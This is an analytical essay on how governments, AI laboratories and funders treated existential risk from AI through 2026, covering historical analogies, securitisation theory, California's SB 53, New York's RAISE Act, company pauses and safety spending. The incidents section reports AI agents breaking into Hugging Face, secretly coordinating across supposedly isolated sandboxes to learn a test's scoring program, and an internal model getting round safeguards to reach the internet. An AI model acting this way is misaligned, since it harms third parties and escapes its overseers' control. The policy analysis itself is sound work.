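In March 1964 a group of activists and scholars, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. One of its three revolutions was "cybernation", the combination of computers and automatic machines, which the group expected to produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. They proposed a guaranteed income for everyone. Another revolution was in weapons, which could now destroy civilization. *The Triple Revolution* discussed both a threat to jobs and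 a threat to humanity, but it did not suggest that cybernation might cause both.

Congress set up a national commission on automation that August, with employers, trade unionists and economists as members. The commission had much better evidence than was available in the other cases, because it could use decades of statistics. Productivity had grown by about 2 per cent a year before 1947 and about 3 per cent since, which was faster but not revolutionary. In its 1966 report, the commission blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand and concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work, a minimum income for families, and more free education.

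By then unemployment had fallen below 4 per cent, from more than 5 per cent in 1964, and most of the recommendations were not adopted. Nobody had to restrain the technology or check that other countries were doing the same. The government could wait for evidence and change course if it was wrong, which is the economic approach to managing technology at its best. But the commission looked only about ten years ahead, and its statistics covered machines that still needed people to run them.

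### Why great powers fail to act

The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against threats to all of humanity. He built on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders persuade an audience that something's survival is in danger. The abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes two competing stories that leaders can tell about a dangerous technology. They can say that it threatens humanity and all countries must restrain themselves, or that a rival threatens the nation, which must get the technology first. Humanity has no government to speak for it, so the outcome depends on which story the great powers accept, and they compete when they fear the rival more than the technology.

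Sears thought three things decide which story prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence and what they want, and what leaders personally believe. All three were unfavourable in 1946. The war had just overturned the balance of power, America's monopoly on the bomb was valuable but temporary, and neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced that the bomb threatened everyone.

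*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) lists ten cases that Sears examined. Four were at least partial successes: the ozone layer, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. The failures were international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI.

Deogin applies the theory to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who followed his work on growth and existential risk with *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read essay arguing that the United States must lead in superintelligence. The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times, and presents China as the main danger. Deogin fears that such writing helps create the race it claims to describe. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that Chinese officials treat threats from AI as challenges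 to social stability and national development.

Some of Sears's classifications are doubtful. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, his Cambridge colleague Belfield (2023) questions whether the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield considers the limits on missile defence that the two superpowers agreed that year an excellent example of cooperation. Both superpowers mostly kept to those limits, which could be verified by satellite, but the Soviet Union massively violated the convention, which had no inspectors.

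The theory also risks being circular. If the only evidence that a great power has accepted the story about humanity is that it acts on it, then acceptance can't explain the action. Sears partly avoids this problem by studying what leaders said and believed before they decided. His evidence is strongest for atomic energy, where both stories were available in 1945 and the records show how leaders came to favor one over the other.

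Sears (2020) wanted governments to adopt "existential security", a policy that takes humankind as the thing to protect. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether this would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Baruch's proposed authority would have needed considerable power to carry out inspections and impose punishments that nobody could veto.

### How much the record can prove

Sears's ten cases are a small sample, and they overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Even if all ten were independent, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 12 to 74 per cent. Reclassifying a single case, such as counting the Biological Weapons Convention as a failure, changes the result noticeably.

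A deeper problem is that only survivors write history. If scientists on 1,000 planets ran an experiment with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone on their planet, about 100 planets would survive, and historians on all of them could write that the alarmists were wrong. Historians on another 1,000 planets, where the experiment was harmless, could write the same thing. A historian who didn't know which kind of planet she lived on would have some reason to think it was the harmless kind, because about ten times as many of those would survive. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning can go. But she couldn't tell from a perfect record of survival alone whether her ancestors were careful, lucky or never in danger.

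Near misses are better evidence, because people survive to report them. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under American harassment reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. These incidents suggest that humanity survived the Cold War partly through luck. Recombinant DNA has no comparable record of near misses, which is a reason to think the original fears about it were exaggerated.

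People had to give up little in the successful cases, which explains the restraint at least as well as fear for humanity does. Refrigerators worked without CFCs, biologists could resume their experiments within months, and mirror molecules are useful without mirror bacteria. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because the United States already had nuclear ones. Warnings about humanity's survival did not produce restraint when it meant giving up something that seemed decisive, as with the atomic bomb.

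Still, the warnings had some effect. Teller's worry led to a calculation that nobody would otherwise have made, and the report on mirror bacteria persuaded biologists to give up their own research. Fear for humanity seems effective at getting people to investigate, and it can be enough to stop them when they have little to lose. It has not led great powers to give up any technology they already considered essential.

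### What AI shares with each case

| Case | Like AI | Unlike AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | A few experts, partly in secret, judge a danger to everyone | Known physics could answer the question before the test |
| Nuclear weapons | Rival powers expect a decisive advantage, and the work needs large facilities | A bomb needs rare material, while anyone can copy a finished AI model |
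| Recombinant DNA | Researchers raised the alarm about a very useful tool | Public funders could impose rules, and few companies were involved |
| Ozone layer | Private companies profit from a product that may harm other countries | Substitutes were cheap, and instruments could measure the harm |
| Mirror life | The first success might be irreversible | There is no market or race between states |
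| Automation in the 1960s | Machines replace human work | Nobody expected the machines to escape human control |

AI does not fully meet any of Mint's five conditions. Researchers disagree about the danger, companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars, the field is large, and the United States and China both want to lead it. Some pioneers, such as Bengio, have turned to safety, but many others are still building more capable models. Mint's comparison therefore explains well why AI researchers have not copied the biologists, and gives little reason to expect that they soon will.

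The comparison with nuclear weapons is more useful because it includes a partial success. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked as well as it did because the leading powers gained from it and because inspectors could look for enriched uranium and plutonium. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialized chips, which inspectors could also find. But the treaty did not require the leading powers to stop building weapons, and the leaders in AI are the most likely to build the dangerous system first.

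It is also unclear whether solving the technical problem would end the danger from AI. The article on lock-in suggests that making AI pursue the right goals may be a long and untidy process, and that a solution may not last. Like nuclear deterrence, AI could then seem fairly safe in any one year but be dangerous over a century. The article quotes an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting AI development, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, but the top rung kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. A company that looks only one rung ahead will usually find a reason to climb.

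## How governments, laboratories and funders treat AI

In May 2023 the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They and hundreds of researchers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing a statement is easy, so laws, budgets and decisions to stop work are better evidence of how seriously companies and governments take the danger.

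### From safety to growth and security

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It did not mention extinction. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test models. In Seoul six months later, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves.

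Governments' emphasis shifted away from AI safety at the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice-President J. D. Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on crime and national security, not on bias. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. The change is smaller than the new names suggest, since the British institute still studies whether people could lose control of AI.

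American federal policy moved the same way. President Biden's order of October 2023 made developers report safety tests of the largest models and also covered privacy, discrimination and disruption to jobs, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan followed in July, along with orders to speed up data centre construction, promote American AI abroad and stop agencies buying ideologically biased models, as Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* reports. The plan called for research on controlling AI, but its title was *Winning the Race*. When a House subcommittee reviewed it in January 2026, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) named innovation and American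 leadership as the goals of future legislation.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier models. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order still aimed to promote innovation and reduce regulation, but it also directed the government to work with companies to protect information systems from attack and intellectual property from theft. By then Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order. In the terms of securitisation theory, the order's referent objects were American networks and inventions, not humanity.

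### What the laws count

Congress had already written the broader concepts into law in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, the narrow meaning that Greaves rejected. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. The act required the government only to assess such risks and plan for them. Legislators used neither term in later laws specifically about AI.

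| Law | Term | Smallest event that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Existential risk | Human extinction |
| United States, 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm to civilization worldwide (no number) |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | The same as in California |
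| European Union, AI Act | Systemic risk | A significant impact on the EU market (no number) |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

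The crash of a full airliner usually kills more than fifty people, and the world's population is about 160 million times that number. A threshold of fifty deaths therefore describes a disaster for a particular group, such as a train's passengers or a hospital's patients, and is far too small even for most of what "catastrophe for a group" covers. Legislators had considered a threshold of 100 people, which a California State Assembly committee analysis gives for an earlier version of SB 53 and PYMNTS reports for the original New York bill. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 made the laws slightly stricter without changing the kind of event they cover.

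The numbers also come with conditions, which matter more. In the text of the Californian law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the harm has to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
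- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The "single incident" requirement excludes all of Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. A million lost jobs would not count, because only deaths, injuries and property damage do. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that California's legislators also left out bias, misinformation and privacy. Both states exempt lawful activity of the federal government. If a government used AI to make itself impossible to remove, under laws it had passed for that purpose, neither statute would treat this as a catastrophic risk.

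The European definition is much broader. It covers risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", so slow damage might count. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. In 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply. It names four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In practice, therefore, Europe and California ask frontier developers to look for many of the same risks.

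The original bill for New York's RAISE Act barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, which the New York State Senate publishes, has no such ban and instead requires each large developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the negotiations also removed a requirement for third-party audits. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company in the law's top category, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

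The company also writes the rules it has to follow. Under both laws it can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

### Small disasters as barriers to large ones

A threshold of 50 deaths could still protect humanity, because all three routes in the Californian list could lead to much larger disasters. A model that can help someone poison a town might help someone else start a pandemic, and a developer that cannot stop its model from killing 60 people cannot credibly claim that it could prevent something worse. A law that applied only to extinction would also be useless for reporting incidents.

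Because the number is low, companies have to look for a danger while it is small. The definitions cover foreseeable risk, so a company has to assess a model before anybody is hurt. Every three months, large developers in California must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, where a loss of control might begin.

This approach works only if small disasters come before large ones and resemble them. Engineers could learn from aircraft crashes because a faulty plane fails regardless of how many others are flying. A capable AI system with the wrong goals might behave well until nobody could stop it. The slow routes to disempowerment never cross the threshold.

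New York's and California's laws treat all risks above their thresholds alike. A model with a 1 per cent chance of killing 60 people and one with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone both pose a "catastrophic risk", and the same maximum fines apply. A company that responded only to the fines would have no more reason to prevent extinction than to prevent a chemical accident. The thresholds are a sensible first step, but nobody has added a higher one for more severe risks.

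### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This nearly reversed the commitment it had made in Seoul, which did not depend on what rivals did.

The most serious incident so far happened in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had believed they were isolated from each other. METR also reported that about 700 had joined the attack, which it thought was mainly an attempt to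 learn how the test's scoring program worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would count as a "critical safety incident" under California's law. Nobody died, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion, so the attack would have to qualify under the clause on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. That clause requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, but not of a real company, so lawyers could argue either side. Because the law may not cover the clearest loss of control to date, it needs a lower reporting threshold for incidents in which only luck prevented serious harm.

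OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got round safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

On 12 September, between those two pauses, Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). One of his reasons was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that democratic governments and industry control the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic committed itself only to the proposal on outside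 evaluators.

The government responded on 29 September, when Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing.

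Six competing companies signed an accord agreeing that outsiders should check their safeguards, and it leaves open the possibility that its measures may become law. But a company can choose a lenient auditor, and the accord does not require it to delay a model after a bad report.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered in November

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed that Congress regulate frontier companies under five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out:

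- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and not only at release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use.
- Every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, much as banks accept supervisors.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
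- A qualified agency would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The second and last of these would create a regulator with the power to stop development before any harm occurs, which American law now lacks. Amodei did not propose figures for the thresholds. He wants federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he would leave companies open to lawsuits.

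Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days.

A 14-day wait would slow research much less than the proposed 60 to 90 days. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory finishes a new model every 180 days and that each one doubles the speed of its research. Without a wait, it does as much research in those 180 days as it would have done in 360 at the old speed. A 14-day wait reduces the 360 to 346, a loss of 4 per cent, and a 75-day wait reduces it to 285, a loss of 21 per cent. Anthropic has therefore tested a wait that would barely slow its research, and Amodei presents all the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

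The six-week delay is a more substantial sacrifice. *'Beyond our control'*, in The Business Times, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent that day, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much, though the price was also recovering from a fall the week before. The company had released two frontier models earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

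OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours later. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, and said companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They complained that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" while it could not tell whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

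Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. Any laboratory can calculate it with little computing power. But the result depends on the text used and on how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both. Further training can also make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its perplexity. OpenAI would use other tests alongside it, and would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

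In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down at home would not be enough. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

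In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complained instead that Amodei asserts that good choices can make the risks very small, but hardly argues for it. The claim is essential to Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a leading company behaves well and others copy it. If the industry's best practice still falls far short of what superintelligence requires, Anthropic mainly adds another competitor to the race.

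### Spending

Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and equipment. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Some of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing, but AI is the main reason for the 77 per cent increase from 2025.

Nobody has a comparable figure for safety research. Philanthropists gave around $100 million in 2024, much of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Britain's institute has an annual budget of about £66 million. Together with smaller public programmes, these might come to $200 million, and $725 billion is about 3,600 times as much. If the true figure for safety is five times higher, the ratio is still about 700 to 1.

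The companies' own safety work is the largest unknown. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks, but he gives no number. If all the companies together spent another $5 billion, a purely illustrative figure, the ratio would be about 140 to 1. Companies' promises are poor evidence of what they spend. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on superintelligence. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. OpenAI had already dissolved the team by the time of the report.

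The ratio does not prove that safety is underfunded. Spending on data centres goes mostly to chips and construction, whereas spending on safety research goes mostly to salaries, and a field of its size could not sensibly spend $100 billion next year. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, counted about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety in 2025, some 600 of them on technical research. The hundred or more people Anthropic is moving are a considerable addition to that number, but a modest expense for a company that investors value at around $1 trillion.

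The budgets are hard to reconcile with the 2023 statement. Anyone who believed that preventing extinction by AI deserved the same priority as preventing nuclear war would probably want to know how much each company spends on it. No government yet requires companies to publish that figure.

### Whether extinction has displaced other concerns

If fear of extinction crowded out concern for present harms, laws and budgets should show it, whatever people tell researchers in headline experiments. Biden's order is evidence that it did not. He signed it two days before the Bletchley summit, when the extinction debate was at its height, and it dealt at length with discrimination, privacy and jobs. Trump's revocation removed the protections against both kinds of harm at once. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Erich Grunewald looked at policy, web searches, and the funding and followers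 of groups that work on present harms, and found little sign that interest in extinction had hurt them.

States can also address extreme and everyday risks at the same time. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act, which covers catastrophic risks from advanced AI, in the same year as rules on chatbots and on disclosing synthetic media. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found that much AI safety research concerns practical problems with present systems, such as how they cope with bad data.

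Britain's AI Security Institute is the best example for the opposing view. Its staff have limited time, and ministers explicitly removed bias from its remit when they renamed it. But they did so to focus on national security and crime, and the change, at least as publicly described, gave no more priority to the risk of extinction.

Comparisons of policy documents suggest that talk of existential risk has had little influence on official language. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, which mapped how words cluster in official texts from 2023 to 2025, found that governments used the same vocabulary of safety and risk for different purposes. The European Union treated AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize, and China as infrastructure for the state to direct. This suggests that officials interpreted the idea of a threat to humanity in terms of the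 work their ministries already did, although a study of words cannot establish what they privately feared.

The evidence for displacement is therefore weak, and what there is suggests that attention has shifted mainly to economic growth and national rivalry, and away from both present harms and the risk of extinction.

### The charge that the warnings serve large companies

Many critics think that AI companies warn of extinction because it is good for business. Some say the warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who complained that the big companies were all boarding the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement. He was responding to claims such as those in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that AI is already speeding up the company's AI development.

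Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. A licence or compulsory audit costs a trillion-dollar company almost nothing and may keep a newcomer out. Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic in some respects. Blocking models above a certain capability would protect any company that had already reached it, and the three export bills he supports would hold back Chinese rivals. He acknowledges in his September essay that people accuse Anthropic of capture.

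The record of lobbying does not fit the simple form of the charge that AI companies want safety laws as a barrier against competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman's support for the fund is a reason to read his essay on limits with some caution, though he could consistently prefer one national or industry standard to many state ones.

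The laws that passed also put most of the burden on large companies. A start-up with revenue below $500 million is exempt from most of their requirements, and an audit would add little to the already high cost of training a frontier model. Amodei would exempt smaller companies too.

Regulatory capture more plausibly explains what the laws leave out. They do not ban dangerous deployments or require audits, and a large company could pay their fines out of an hour's revenue. The public warnings, however, may have made the laws harder to weaken. A company can be sincere about a danger and still prefer the remedy that costs it least, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the danger is real.

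### Measures that both approaches support, and two that they do not

Audits are the easiest measure for people with economic concerns and people who fear extinction to agree on. A buyer cannot tell whether a model is safe, just as a shareholder cannot check a company's books, and an insurer needs independent evidence before it can set a premium. People who fear extinction want the same auditor to test whether a model deceives people or would help them develop weapons. The two groups differ on when audits should start. A check before release is enough to protect customers, but a model that might escape is already dangerous while its developers are using it, so Amodei wants assessments to begin at the training stage.

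Incident reporting also helps manage AI as both an economic and an existential problem. It gives economists the kind of accident statistics that made cars safer, and gives people worried about losing control of AI their only systematic record of near misses. Companies must report within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. But the reports are exempt from public records laws, and California's first anonymized summary isn't due until January 2027, a year before New York's. Until then, outsiders will depend on what companies choose to disclose.

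The economic and existential approaches diverge on pauses, because a pause is certain to sacrifice growth for an uncertain benefit. The pauses of 2026 were short and came from individual companies, mostly after something had gone wrong. They show that a frontier laboratory can stop for weeks and survive. An economist could accept all of them as ordinary product safety, like a carmaker halting a production line. The multi-year slowdown that Lifland wants would need a treaty and an existential justification.

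Open models are even harder to manage. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and alter the model. This lowers prices and helps small firms and poor countries, which is a strong economic reason to allow it. But nobody can recall the weights once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, have disagreed all year about open models and chip sales to China.

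The dispute also divides people who worry about existential risk. Restricting open models would make it harder for a small group to build a pathogen, but easier for a few companies or one government to hold all the most capable AI. People who fear extinction above all will probably accept that tradeoff, but those more worried about permanent rule by a minority may not. Congress will have to take a position if it turns Amodei's principles into law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and The Business Times reports that their victories have made safety legislation more likely.
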